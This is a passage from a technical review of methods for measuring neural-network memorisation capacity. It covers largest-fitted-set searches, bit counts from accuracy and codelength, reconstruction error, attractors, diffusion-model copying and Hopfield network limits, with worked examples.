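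The outcome depended on the length of training. With short runs and large sets, no network tested fitted every item, so N\* did not exist. After a million steps, N\* was nearly proportional to P. The optimiser, the batch size (the number of items used for each update) and the learning rate (the size of the updates) slightly affected its exact value.

Geiger and colleagues then located the limit more precisely by keeping the network at about 8,000 parameters and varying the number of points, training for up to ten million steps. Below 2.8 points per parameter, or about 22,400 points, the networks fitted every point. Above 2.9, training settled with roughly a quarter of the points missing the required margin. In between, training had not finished after ten million steps. The limit was the same for networks with two, three and five hidden layers.

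Friedland and Krell had argued that no network can fit more than half of all labellings once there are two random points per weight. Geiger and colleagues' networks fitted nearly three points per weight. Luck might explain a single fitted labelling, but it is unlikely to explain the same sharp limit at three depths. Two labels per weight is the correct limit for a perceptron, but networks with hidden layers can exceed it.

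In principle, enlarging the dataset and shrinking the network should find the same limit. When *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* tried both, the largest set measured at each width was between 21% smaller and 35% larger than the size implied by the search for the smallest width. Shrinking the network is convenient when the dataset is fixed, as with a finite collection of photographs, and it lets experimenters compare datasets directly. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects loss landscape and generalization* (2018) reports that images of handwritten digits needed far fewer parameters than the same number of random points. But changing the network's size gives coarser steps, because an experimenter can add items one at a time, while widening a network's hidden layers from 50 to 51 units adds about 4% to the connections between them.

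### False failures and lucky successes

A false failure occurs when a network fails to fit a set that it could fit in another run, which can happen by chance alone. Härmä and colleagues trained a 512-parameter transformer 1,000 times on the easy task of learning 16 sequences of eight tokens, and recorded how many epochs it needed to learn them all. They expected the times to follow a negative binomial distribution, which has a long tail of slow runs. With any fixed limit on training time, some of those slow runs would be counted as failures.

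Retries help, but the number needed depends on how many labellings are tested and how often a run succeeds. Suppose each run has an even chance of fitting a labelling that the network can represent. Four attempts then all fail 6% of the time, which is tolerable if there is only one labelling per set. In a strict shattering test with 16,384 labellings, four attempts at each would produce about 1,000 false failures, and one is enough to rule out the set. With 20 attempts, the chance of any false failure drops to 1.6%. But if each run succeeds only 30% of the time, even 20 attempts leave about 13 false failures. Such failures could explain part of Friedland and Krell's shortfall of 2h points.

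More retries also raise the reported capacity. At a size where each run has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four attempts and 88% with 20. Two laboratories with identical networks could report different capacities because one made more attempts, so reports of capacity should include the number of attempts. The share of runs that succeed at each size would be more informative.

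Other false failures are systematic, so retrying will not remove them. Attri and Guth trained convolutional networks on images of random pixels in two ways. When they kept the batch size and learning rate constant, one of their wider networks memorised every set. When they increased both in proportion to the size of the set, the same network failed to memorise sets of 12,500 images or more within the limit of 100 epochs. With only the second method, this failure would have looked like a limit of the network. Randomly drawn batches can also cause false failures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* found that a single unlucky batch could undo so much progress that a network did not memorise its set in the time allowed.

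### How strict the threshold is

Under a 100% rule, one wrong item out of 50,000 counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues' AlexNet, another convolutional network, fitted 99.82% of the random CIFAR-10 labels, leaving 90 errors. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34%, leaving about 330. Under this rule, both networks have a capacity below 50,000, although they learned nearly all of the labels.

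Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues repeated their analysis with a threshold of 98%, which both of those networks would pass, and report no significant difference. This is to be expected if accuracy falls from perfect to poor over a narrow range of dataset sizes. However, a looser threshold makes it necessary to correct for guessing again. With coin-toss labels, a network that scores 98% has stored about 96% of the items.

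Some criteria are stricter than 100% accuracy. Geiger and colleagues mostly used a loss that falls to zero only when the network gets every point right by a set margin. Near the capacity limit, a network can miss the margin on many points and still classify nearly all of them correctly, so this criterion gives a somewhat lower capacity. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* requires perfect accuracy for 50 consecutive iterations, which excludes runs that reach 100% only briefly.

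### What the search costs

The strict test becomes impractical first. For sets of more than 15 points, Friedland and Krell needed at least 16,384 successful training runs to pass a single set, and their networks had only one hidden layer and fewer than 50 weights. A search with one labelling per set needs far less computation but can still take hundreds or thousands of hours. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used about 3,000 hours of GPU time for their whole study. Härmä and colleagues trained about 500 models in 260 hours on a faster GPU, mostly with their shortcut. Runs close to the limit take up much of the time because training slows sharply there.

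Attri and Guth avoided the step-by-step search by training on a grid. They combined eight network widths with five set sizes, three kinds of data and two training policies, for 240 runs. Each run stopped at 100% accuracy or after 100 epochs, and the grid took 11.4 GPU-hours. They estimated the boundary between success and failure by interpolating between the grid points. This makes the estimate less precise, because neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of two and a network that learns too slowly to finish in 100 epochs is counted the same as one that cannot fit the set.

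Friedland and Krell suggest another way to reduce computation, which is to measure a small representative part of a network and scale up the result. This is reliable only if capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights.

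## Counting recalled items and stored bits in an overfilled network

Finding the largest set that a network fits perfectly takes many runs, because each run shows only whether the network fits one set. Experimenters can instead train the network once on more items than it can hold and measure how much it retains. This measurement barely changes if one item among thousands is unusually hard to learn.

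Deciding what counts as retained is the hard part, because an overfilled network may reproduce some items in full or have learned a little about every item. Researchers have counted correct answers, converted accuracy into bits, and used the probabilities the network assigns. These methods can give very different totals for the same network.

### Counting correct answers

The simplest measure is a shortcut that Härmä and colleagues call the maximum attainable capacity (MAC). It is the number of sequences whose last token a transformer predicts correctly after training on a library too large for it to memorise completely. They compared MAC with the maximum library size (MLS), the largest library that a network memorises completely, by measuring both on one-layer transformers. They varied the vector size, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and the number of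 parameters rose with it.

Subtracting the 250 correct answers expected from guessing left MAC close to MLS for small vectors but below it for larger ones. The larger networks retained fewer sequences from a library of 32,000 than they could memorise from a smaller library.

Härmä and colleagues don't give a reason for this. The correction for guessing is too small to explain it, because subtracting the full 250 removes only one sequence too many for every 128 stored, or less than 1%. More likely, training ended too early. They stopped each run when the count had not improved for several epochs, and a larger network may improve slowly enough on an oversized library to trigger that rule. In a related test, the count for the larger vectors seemed to rise when they froze part of each network. They suspected that the fully trainable networks needed more iterations.

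The training objective may also contribute. Training lowers the average loss over all 32,000 sequences, and a network can lower this loss without raising MAC by making many correct tokens somewhat more probable, but not the most probable.

A network that has fitted a whole library has certainly stored it, so MLS is a lower bound on what the network can hold. Where MAC is smaller, it is a looser lower bound. Härmä and colleagues preferred MAC for their main experiments because they considered it closer to how people use transformers. Those experiments used a library of 16,000 sequences, which was probably too small for the largest networks. As the vectors grew, the counts levelled off at or slightly below 16,000. A count that close to the size of the library is little help in estimating how much more the network could hold.

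### Comparing a classifier with a lookup table

Rong, Khant and colleagues, in *The Label Recorder Method* (2021), apply the same idea to any classifier. They train it on random labels, test it on the same data and call its accuracy the label recording score. Their benchmark is a "rote memoriser", a lookup table that stores a fixed number of items and guesses the labels of the rest. With two possible labels, a table of m entries has an expected accuracy on d items of

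$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{2d}$$

once d exceeds m. A table with 100 entries would score 100% on 100 items, 60% on 500 and 51% on 5,000. An experimenter can compare a classifier's scores with such curves to estimate how many items it holds. For example, AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules, closely followed the curve for 100 entries. Solving the formula for m gives the usual correction for lucky guesses.

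Rong and colleagues tested only methods other than neural networks, and one of these methods shows how the item count can mislead. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all its training data and labels an input by a vote among the k closest stored points. When k is 6 and the input is a training item, one vote comes from the item itself and five come from randomly labelled neighbours. The classifier is then right 65.6% of the time, however large the dataset. The correction for guessing converts this into 31% of items memorised, which is about 310 out of 1,000 or 3,100 out of 10,000. But each item's own vote only makes its correct label slightly more likely, and the formula adds up these small advantages as if the classifier had memorised some items completely and the rest not at all.

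Networks may also spread stored information in this way, so an item count based on accuracy alone is correct only if the network behaves like a lookup table.

### Converting accuracy into bits

Collins and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring the mutual information between the network's answers and the true labels, which is the number of bits the answers reveal about the labels. For b coin-toss labels and an accuracy of p, their correction for guessing therefore gives b(1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)) stored bits.

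Suppose a network answers 90% of 1,000 labels correctly. Someone who has its answers could recover every label after learning which 100 answers are wrong. It takes up to 469 bits to identify those 100, so the answers themselves supply the other 531 of the 1,000 bits. The table applies the formula to four made-up results:

| Labels offered | Accuracy | Labels stored, if the network guesses the rest | Stored bits |
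|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100% | 600 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 800 | 531 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 1,200 | 556 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 2,000 | 290 |

The network stores more at 80% accuracy on 2,000 labels than at 90% on 1,000, because the larger set more than makes up for the lower accuracy. The increase is 5% in bits but 50% in recalled labels. The two measures disagree even more at 10,000 labels, where the number of recalled labels is the highest in the table and the number of bits is the lowest.

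The bit count is more cautious than the count of recalled items. By a standard result of information theory, about 556 bits is the smallest memory that could produce 80% accuracy on 2,000 coin-toss labels. A network that stored 1,200 labels outright and guessed the rest would reach the same accuracy, but inefficiently, since the best possible code could use 1,200 bits to get 92% right. Accuracy alone doesn't show how efficiently the network stores labels, so the bit count is only the minimum it must have stored.

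### Five bits per parameter in recurrent networks

Collins and colleagues used this measure on six kinds of recurrent network with one, two or four layers. Each network received a random binary input, applied its weights for five time steps and then had to output the coin-toss label for that input. An automatic tuner chose the number of labels, from a tenth of the number of parameters to ten times that number, along with the optimiser, learning rate, length of training and other settings. Each run trained the network to reduce the usual classification loss, and the tuner then used the number of stored bits to choose settings for the next run. It made more than 1,000 attempts at each network size.

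The number of stored bits rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, over several orders of magnitude. The networks stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5 across all types and depths. Collins and colleagues trust the results from larger networks more, because biases make up a larger share of the parameters in small ones.

Luck could have added very little to the best result of 1,000 attempts. A network that guesses every label will score slightly above or below 50% by chance, which the formula converts into 0.7 bits on average. The best of 1,000 such networks would reach about 8 bits, regardless of the number of labels. This is negligible for a network with thousands of parameters.

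The tuner chose sets only slightly larger than the number of bits stored, so the best networks got nearly every label right. For example, if the stored bits equalled 90% of the number of labels, the accuracy was 98.7%. The five-bit figure therefore comes from networks that were barely overfilled. If a network stores labels one by one, the formula gives a higher bit count on such sets than on much larger ones. A network with room for exactly 600 labels scores 600 bits on a set of 600. On a set of 1,200, it would guess half of the labels and get 75% right overall, which the formula counts as only 226 bits.

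### Codelength

A network's probabilities contain more information than its bare answers, because they distinguish a confident answer from a guess. Morris and colleagues use them to count stored bits through the codelength, the number of bits needed to encode an item with the help of the model. If the model assigns a sequence the probability p, a standard compression program can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. For random sequences, the method has six steps:

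1. Draw N sequences of S tokens, with each token drawn uniformly from V possibilities. Without a trained model, a sequence takes S log₂ V bits to encode, so the whole set takes N S log₂ V.
2. Train a new model on the set for a fixed number of steps.
3. Find the codelength of each training sequence by adding up −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to each correct token.
4. Subtract the codelength from S log₂ V. The difference is the number of bits stored about that sequence, or zero if the difference is negative.
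5. Add up the stored bits over all sequences.
6. Repeat with larger sets until the total stops rising. The highest total is the capacity.

Suppose a trained model has narrowed every token of a 64-token, 704-bit sequence down to four equally likely candidates. Identifying the right candidates takes 2 more bits per token, or 128 for the sequence, so the model has stored the other 576 bits. It would still almost never reproduce the sequence, because it would have to guess correctly among four candidates 64 times in a row. The sequence would therefore add nothing to a count of perfectly recalled sequences, even though the model has stored 82% of its information.

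Luck is even less of a concern here than with accuracy. A model with no information about a random sequence has at most a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of saving k bits on it, so it would save 20 bits on at most about one sequence in a million.

Setting negative differences to zero can change the total considerably. If the plain code takes 704 bits per sequence, and the model's code takes 504 bits for one sequence and 904 for another, the total is 200 stored bits with this rule and zero without it. The rule is fair because one extra bit per sequence is enough to mark which code to use. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applies the method to random labels without this rule, so a confident mistake reduces the total. With 115 possible labels, giving the correct one a probability of 1 in 1,000 subtracts 3.1 bits.

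### About 3.6 bits per parameter in transformers

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters from scratch, for one million steps each. As the datasets grew, the number of bits each model stored levelled off, at a higher plateau for larger models. Their figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter comes from these plateaus.

Their model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored at most 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 per parameter. That is 3.1 megabytes, enough for about 35,650 complete sequences of 704 bits each. Over a set of 100,000 sequences, the same total would average 251 bits per sequence. The total would be the same whether the model held about a third of the sequences completely or about a third of the information in each.

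For the runs in which the total number of stored bits dropped on the largest datasets, the paper's text doesn't match the table that lists the 6.86-million-parameter model. The text says an "8M" model stored about 3.6 million bits in those runs. If "8M" means eight million parameters, that is only about 0.45 bits per parameter. A model with one million parameters would be expected to hold about 3.6 million bits, so either the model size or the totals are probably misprinted. The table's figures are safer to use because they agree with the headline result.

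The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has a slightly different title, *How much can language models memorize?*, and gives the same estimate of about 3.6 bits. Its abstract mentions models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity measurements on random data stop at 20 million. Applying the figure to a model with billions of parameters therefore means extrapolating by a factor of a hundred or more.

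Tan and colleagues later reproduced the result with their own code. They trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter language model on random sequences and measured 3.95 ± 0.16 bits per parameter. The closest comparison is the 3.83 bits that Morris and colleagues report for models trained at the same numerical precision.

Their experiments with adapters also show what a plateau looks like. One adapter with 197,000 trainable parameters gave these results after 128,000 steps:

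| Sequences offered | Bits offered | Bits stored | Stored bits per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.4 million | 620,000 | 303 |
| 4,096 | 2.9 million | 620,000 | 151 |
| 8,192 | 5.8 million | 653,000 | 80 |

The adapter stored only 5% more bits when given four times as much data. On average it stored 43% of each sequence in the smallest set and 11% in the largest, so the number of perfectly recalled sequences could have fallen sharply while the number of stored bits hardly changed.

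*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* estimates capacity by fitting a straight line to the total bits stored by networks of many sizes. The line has a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter and an intercept of 625 bits. Because of the intercept, dividing total bits by the number of parameters would give a slightly higher figure for small networks, about 0.85 bits per parameter at 10,000 parameters. The difference is negligible at a million parameters.

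### Counting bits of factual knowledge

Allen-Zhu and Li also count bits from a model's probabilities, but on their fictional biographies. Much of that text is ordinary English, so they sum the loss only over the tokens that carry facts (names and personal details).

Suppose there are N people, whose names come from a pool of N₀ possible names, and each person has one of S₀ possible combinations of details. If the model needs on average A bits to encode a name and B bits to encode the details that belong to it, the stored knowledge is

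$$N(\log_2 N_0 - A) + N(\log_2 S_0 - B)$$

bits. A perfect model needs no bits for the details, so B = 0. It still can't know which person the next biography will describe, so A can't fall below log₂ N. With a pool of 160 million names and 47.6 bits of details per person, a perfect model of one million people stores 54.9 million bits. If it needed 10 bits to encode each person's details, the total would drop by 10 million.

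They trained models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people, presenting each fact 1,000 times. Across model sizes, the best models consistently stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. Models that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly all the facts. A model with about 31 million parameters should therefore be large enough for the million people in the example, while one with fewer than 24 million should be too small.

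Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that the weights must hold at least as many bits as their formula counts, apart from small terms, because a model with few possible weight settings can't predict many different random datasets well. If training stores B bits on average over freshly drawn datasets, the weights must have at least about 2ᴮ possible settings. This holds for any optimiser.

The formula leaves out some of the information in the weights. A model also has to learn the sentence patterns and which 300 universities and 263 employers can appear, but the count for the biographies treats those lists as known in advance. The figure of two bits per parameter therefore covers only factual knowledge, and the network's total storage must be somewhat higher.

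A low codelength means that the model can predict a fact in its original setting, but a user may ask for the fact in another way. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models further to answer questions such as when a given person was born, and found that the models could supply the knowledge they had stored. Their training text described each person in many different wordings, which makes stored facts easier to retrieve through questions. Tan and colleagues note that the number of bits stored in their adapters does not measure how much an attacker could extract.

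### Why the results are lower bounds

All of these totals depend on how well the experimenters trained the network. Collins and colleagues write that, despite many tuning runs, they cannot claim to have trained any of their models perfectly. They repeated training 100 times with the best settings and saw no serious deviations, but they used a bracket-counting task rather than random labels. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the reading for the fully trained model rose from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.95 after 256,000, and was still rising slowly.

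Experimenters accept a measurement as close to the network's limit only if a larger dataset does not raise it and longer training raises it only a little. A plateau across dataset sizes meets only the first condition, because every run on the plateau may have stopped too early. Experimenters also try only a few dataset sizes, so the true maximum may lie between them.

Even with perfect training, adding up stored information item by item can underestimate the total. Suppose a network has learned that two coin-toss labels are equal, but not what they are. It gives each label a probability of one half, so the count for each label is zero bits. Yet the network has stored one bit about the pair, since anyone who learns one label can work out the other. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent items, the sum over single items never exceeds the information stored about the whole dataset.

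Experiments of this kind can give a lower bound on capacity but not an upper bound. The only certain upper limit is the number of bits the computer uses to store each parameter, such as 8, 16 or 32, and all the measured figures are far below the precision used in training.

Comparing networks by their lower bounds can also mislead, because the network with the lower reading may only be slower to train. Training for longer can test for this. Tan and colleagues compared full training with several kinds of adapter, using runs ranging from 16,000 to 256,000 steps. Every reading rose with longer training, but the ranking stayed the same.

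## Measuring recall by reconstruction error

A label or a token is either right or wrong, but a network that reproduces images rarely gets every pixel exactly right. Experimenters therefore measure how far its version lies from the stored pattern, usually by the mean squared error. For a pattern with d values x₁ to x_d and a reproduction y₁ to y_d, this is

$$D = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

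If every pixel of a recalled image is off by 0.1, the mean squared error D is 0.01. Whether that is good depends on how much the patterns vary. A network that has stored nothing about individual patterns can still output their average, which gives an error equal to the variance s of the patterns. The ratio D/s is therefore more informative than D alone. It is 0 for perfect recall and 1 for a network that does no better than outputting the average.

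Härmä and colleagues mention that researchers commonly plot the error against the number of patterns the network had to memorise. The error should stay near zero until the network is full, then rise and level off near s. A network that stores 1,000 patterns perfectly and answers with the average for all others would have an error of zero at 1,000 patterns, 50% of the variance at 2,000 and 90% at 10,000.

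The rise can be much steeper in a Hopfield network, an early design in which each stored pattern is a state that the network settles into. Pham (2026) recounts in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that one with N units and the classical storage rule holds about 0.14N random patterns, or 140 for 1,000 units. Beyond that load, interference between the patterns destroys all of them at once.

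### Copying instead of memorising

An autoencoder is a network trained to output its own input. If it learns to copy, it will reconstruct any image well, including images it has never seen, so a low error when it is given the full image isn't evidence that it memorised the image. Using random pixels doesn't solve this problem, because although the network can't learn a rule that predicts them, it can still copy them from the input.

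Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained an autoencoder on 2,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. When given 58,000 digits it had not seen, it reproduced them with an average error of 0.0135. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, outputting the average digit for every image would give an error of about 0.067, so the network eliminated about four fifths of that error on images it could not have stored.

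Comparing the error on training images with the error on unseen ones at least exposes the problem. In this case, training had continued until the error on the 2,000 training digits fell below 10⁻⁸, over a million times lower than on unseen digits, so the network had clearly stored something about the training digits. But the gap doesn't show how much it stored, since a network that copies everything and is slightly more precise near its training images would also produce a gap.

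Reconstruction error is a safer measure of recall when the network is not shown the image during the test. An experimenter can instead prompt the network with an index, such as "image 31,407", and have it reconstruct the picture. An index into 50,000 images carries only 15.6 bits, so almost all the detail in a correct answer must come from the weights.

Another option is to train the network to output the next image in a sequence, so that copying the input gives the wrong output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with 389 frames of the Disney film *Steamboat Willie*, treating the first frame as the one that follows the last. When they started the network from random noise and kept feeding its output back in, it replayed the whole sequence.

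### Images that attract nearby inputs

The same feedback loop works with an ordinary autoencoder. Starting from noise, a network that only copies its input will return the same noise, while one that has memorised its training images may converge to one of them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call a training image an attractor if the network maps it to itself and repeated passes from every sufficiently similar input converge to it.

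They test this with the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input change the output. Near an image that the network reproduces exactly, each pass multiplies a small deviation by this matrix. If all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, repeated passes shrink every small deviation toward zero. For example, if the largest eigenvalue is 0.5, ten passes would typically reduce a deviation to about a thousandth of its original size. If the network copied every input exactly, all the eigenvalues would equal 1 and deviations would never shrink.

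In their main experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a fully connected autoencoder of depth 10, with 1,024 units per layer, on 500 ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. Once the error had fallen below 10⁻⁸, all 500 images passed the eigenvalue test. They also looked for spurious attractors, which are stable outputs that match no training image. They started the network from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of random noise and found none. By the rule of three, at most about one in 20,000 starts of this kind would lead to a spurious attractor. Some of their other networks did have spurious attractors.

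The 500 images are a lower bound on what this network could hold, because the experiment did not search for a maximum. The network has about 34 million weights, and the images contain only 6.1 million colour values.

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that an image is an attractor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained smaller autoencoders on 100 black-and-white photographs, using different optimisers and activation functions (the functions that units apply to their summed inputs). Across the runs that reached an error below 10⁻⁵, the number of images that became attractors ranged from 2 to 100, although these networks would look almost equal if judged by error alone.

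Storing examples as attractors is also harder than storing them as a sequence. An autoencoder with one hidden layer of 512 units stored none of 100 MNIST digits as attractors, and it took 31 layers of that width to store 99. When the digits formed a single sequence, one hidden layer was enough to recover all 100. A sequence is stable if deviations shrink over a full cycle, even if they grow at some steps.

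Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that attractors form, but only for networks trained on a single example with special starting weights. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) shows that when a network is trained on several examples, whether attractors form depends on the norm (overall magnitude) of the inputs, so the single-example case is not enough to explain the others. Each network therefore has to be tested for attractors.

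### From error to a count of recalled images

To count recalled items, experimenters set a limit on reconstruction error and count every reproduction that falls within it. In *Universal Hopfield Networks*, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and counted an image as recalled if its squared pixel errors added up to less than 50. Their networks are not trained but hold the images directly in a matrix, so the results show how well the networks retrieve stored images from damaged versions, not how much a network can store through training.

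A fixed sum is much stricter for large images than for small ones:

| Images | Values per image | Mean squared error allowed | Typical error per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.064 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

The MNIST tolerance is probably too loose. The summed squared error between an individual digit and the average digit has a mean of about 53, so with a tolerance of 50, one blurred average would count as a correct recall of many different digits. This matters because some of the networks in the comparison return a blend of stored images.

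Millidge and colleagues chose the threshold of 50 by eye, so that reproductions almost indistinguishable from the original would count as recalled. They then checked this choice by varying the threshold on CIFAR-10. The share of recalled images hardly changed around 50 and rose quickly only at much higher thresholds, and the pattern was about the same for all three similarity measures they tried. This suggests that most attempts end either close to the right image or far from it, so the exact threshold makes little difference. They did not report the same check for MNIST.

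A sensible tolerance must be smaller than the error from always returning the average image. It must also be smaller than the distance to the nearest other stored image, or the network could return the wrong image and still pass. The second condition is easy to meet with independent random patterns, because two of them differ by 2s on average, twice the error from always returning the average pattern. Photographs can be much closer together, particularly if the collection contains near-duplicates.

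### From error to bits

A tolerance discards information about how close each reproduction is. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with approximate copies, makes use of it. To reproduce independent Gaussian (normally distributed) values of variance s with a mean squared error of D, a memory needs at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{s}{D}$$

bits per value. At D = s this is zero, since the average requires no memory of individual patterns. An error of 25% of the variance takes 1 bit per value, and an error of 1% takes 3.32 bits, or about 2,600 bits for an image of 784 independent pixels.

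Correlated pixels need fewer bits because each one helps to predict its neighbours. Storing two pixels with an error of 1% takes 5.4 bits if their correlation is 0.9, compared with 6.6 bits if they are uncorrelated. If all 784 pixels always had the same value as each other, 3.32 bits would be enough for the whole image.

The formula can also overstate the bits for values that are not Gaussian. A pixel that is black or white with equal probability never needs more than one bit, however small the error. Ordinary image files have 256 levels per colour value, so 8 bits are enough. At the error of 10⁻⁸ that Radhakrishnan and colleagues reached, the formula would give more than 11 bits for a typical pixel value. Experimenters who want a reliable bit count should therefore use Gaussian random patterns, and they must not show the network the pattern it has to reproduce.

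The formula also shows why the curve of error against load can take different shapes. Suppose a network has just enough memory for 1,000 Gaussian patterns at an error of 1%. Given more patterns, it could store 1,000 of them and answer with the average for the rest, or it could divide the same number of bits evenly:

| Patterns offered | Error if it stores 1,000 | Error if it divides its bits evenly |
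|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 10% |
| 4,000 | 75% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 63% |

As with token sequences, the number of stored bits is the same in both cases, but in the second, almost no patterns would count as recalled under a strict tolerance once the network is overfilled.

### The largest set a diffusion model copies

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, so they don't need an input image. In theory, a model that minimised its training loss perfectly would produce only copies of its training images. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) measure this copying by effective model memorisation, the size of the largest training set for which at least 90% of the generated images are copies. A generated image counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than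 a third of its distance to the second nearest.

This rule adapts to how crowded the training set is, but it can miss slightly imperfect copies of images that have near-duplicates. Pham uses an absolute distance instead. For a model at the right load, a histogram of distances from generated images to their nearest training image has two peaks, and Pham sets the threshold between them. Pham also found spurious images, which the model generates repeatedly but which match no training image. They were most common at loads where the model shifted from copying to generating new images. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) proposes a measure called model information, which correlates strongly with existing measures of memorisation and changes predictably with the size of the training set and the model's capacity.

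For their basic model, Gu and colleagues found a limit of about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The share of copies was 92% with 1,000 training images, 61% with 2,000 and 9% with 5,000. When they reduced the images from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 pixels, the limit rose to slightly over 4,000. Each of the smaller images has a quarter as many colour values, so both limits equal about three million values.

A 56-million-parameter diffusion model failed to copy CIFAR-10, while a smaller classifier was able to memorise nearly all of the random labels given to ImageNet pictures. But the labels for 1.28 million ImageNet pictures come to only about 13 million bits, whereas the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images take up 1.2 billion bits uncompressed.

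A model reproduces far more of its training images when each one has its own label. Gu and colleagues labelled the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images this way and trained a model to generate images from the labels. More than 65% of its output copied training images, compared with none for the same kind of model without labels. The researchers suggest that the labels make the stored images easier to access. The model also needs extra weights to process the labels, and this added capacity may explain part of the increase.

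The measured limit also depends on training time. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with four million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces. It began to produce copies after about 300 updates per training image. An experimenter who stopped every run at one million updates would therefore find a limit of roughly 3,000 images, even if the network could memorise more with longer training. Bonnaire and colleagues expect copying to disappear regardless of training time only when the training set exceeds a larger size that depends on the model.

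Gu and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs on every set, so the number of updates grew in proportion to the set's size. If the same rule applied to their models, a lack of training time alone could not explain the fall from 92% to 9%.

Wider networks start copying their training data much sooner. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a model of width 4,096 had memorised over 95% of its data within 4,000 epochs, while one of width 256 had barely reached 10% after 100,000. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that most practical training sets are so large that copying would not begin within any reasonable training budget.

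## Recall from partial or corrupted cues

An associative memory retrieves a stored item when given part of the item, a damaged copy of it or something linked to it. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) compares recall to a ball rolling downhill. The ball's position is the network's current state, and each stored item should lie at the bottom of its own valley. The bottom is an attractor, and the valley is its basin of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the network settles on that item. With a wider basin, the network can recover the right item from a more damaged cue.

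The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Store P random items in a new network.
2. Make a cue from each item by deleting a stated share of it, flipping that share of its bits or replacing it with random values.
3. Run the network from each cue until its state stops changing or it reaches a fixed number of steps.
4. Count the results that match the original item within a stated tolerance. The share that match is the recall rate.
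5. Repeat with fresh damage, other cue sizes and other values of P.

Plotting recall rate against the number of stored patterns gives a curve for one level of cue damage and a surface for several. A single capacity figure therefore requires a fixed level of damage and a recall rate that counts as success. Suppose a network recalls 95% of 200 patterns when 10% of the bits in each cue are wrong, but only 60% when 30% are wrong. If success means recalling 90% of the patterns, the network's capacity is at least 200 patterns at the lower level of damage but less than 200 at the higher one.

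The same data show how wide the basins are. Härmä and colleagues write that the only way to study a basin is to plot the number of successful recalls against the number of errors in the cue.

Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction*, search for the largest number of patterns a network can store with 90% error-free recall. They start with as many patterns as the network has units, then add patterns when recall is above 90% and remove some when it is below. They make smaller changes as recall nears 90%, and stop when the last 20 changes nearly cancel out. For one network of 256 units, searches starting from 200 and 400 patterns gave an average of 312 patterns, with a standard deviation of 4.3.

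### Three capacities for one Hopfield network

In a Hopfield network, every unit has the value +1 or −1, and a pattern gives a value to each of the N units. The classical storage rule sets the weight between units i and j directly from the P patterns, without an optimiser:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}-d_{ij}}{N}$$

Here a is the number of patterns in which the two units have the same value and d is the number in which they differ, so the weight between units that usually agree is positive. During recall, each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight between them, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new value.

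Cruciani (2022), in *On the capacity of neural networks*, works out when this fails. If the network starts in a stored pattern, the total at each unit is the correct value plus interference from the other patterns. For random patterns, the interference is roughly normally distributed with mean zero and variance P/N. A unit flips to the wrong value if the interference opposes the correct value and is larger than 1, which happens with probability

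$$P_e = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\operatorname{erf}\sqrt{\frac{N}{2P}}\right)$$

where erf is the error function of the normal distribution. With 1,000 units and 138 patterns, this is 0.37%, so about four units flip at first. Those flips disturb other units, and the network settles with about 16 wrong. This is the highest load at which recall still works, provided that 16 wrong bits in 1,000 are acceptable.

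Härmä and colleagues quote a lower limit of just under N/(2 ln N), or 72 patterns. At that load, each unit has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unstable, so roughly 91% of the patterns have no unstable units. If every bit of every pattern must be right with 99% probability, Cruciani's limit is N/(4 ln N), or 36 patterns.

| What must be correct | Limit | Patterns, N = 1,000 | Bits per weight |
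|---|---|---|---|
| About 98.4% of the bits | 0.138N | 138 | 0.24 |
| All bits of a typical pattern | N/(2 ln N) | 72 | 0.14 |
| All bits of all patterns | N/(4 ln N) | 36 | 0.07 |

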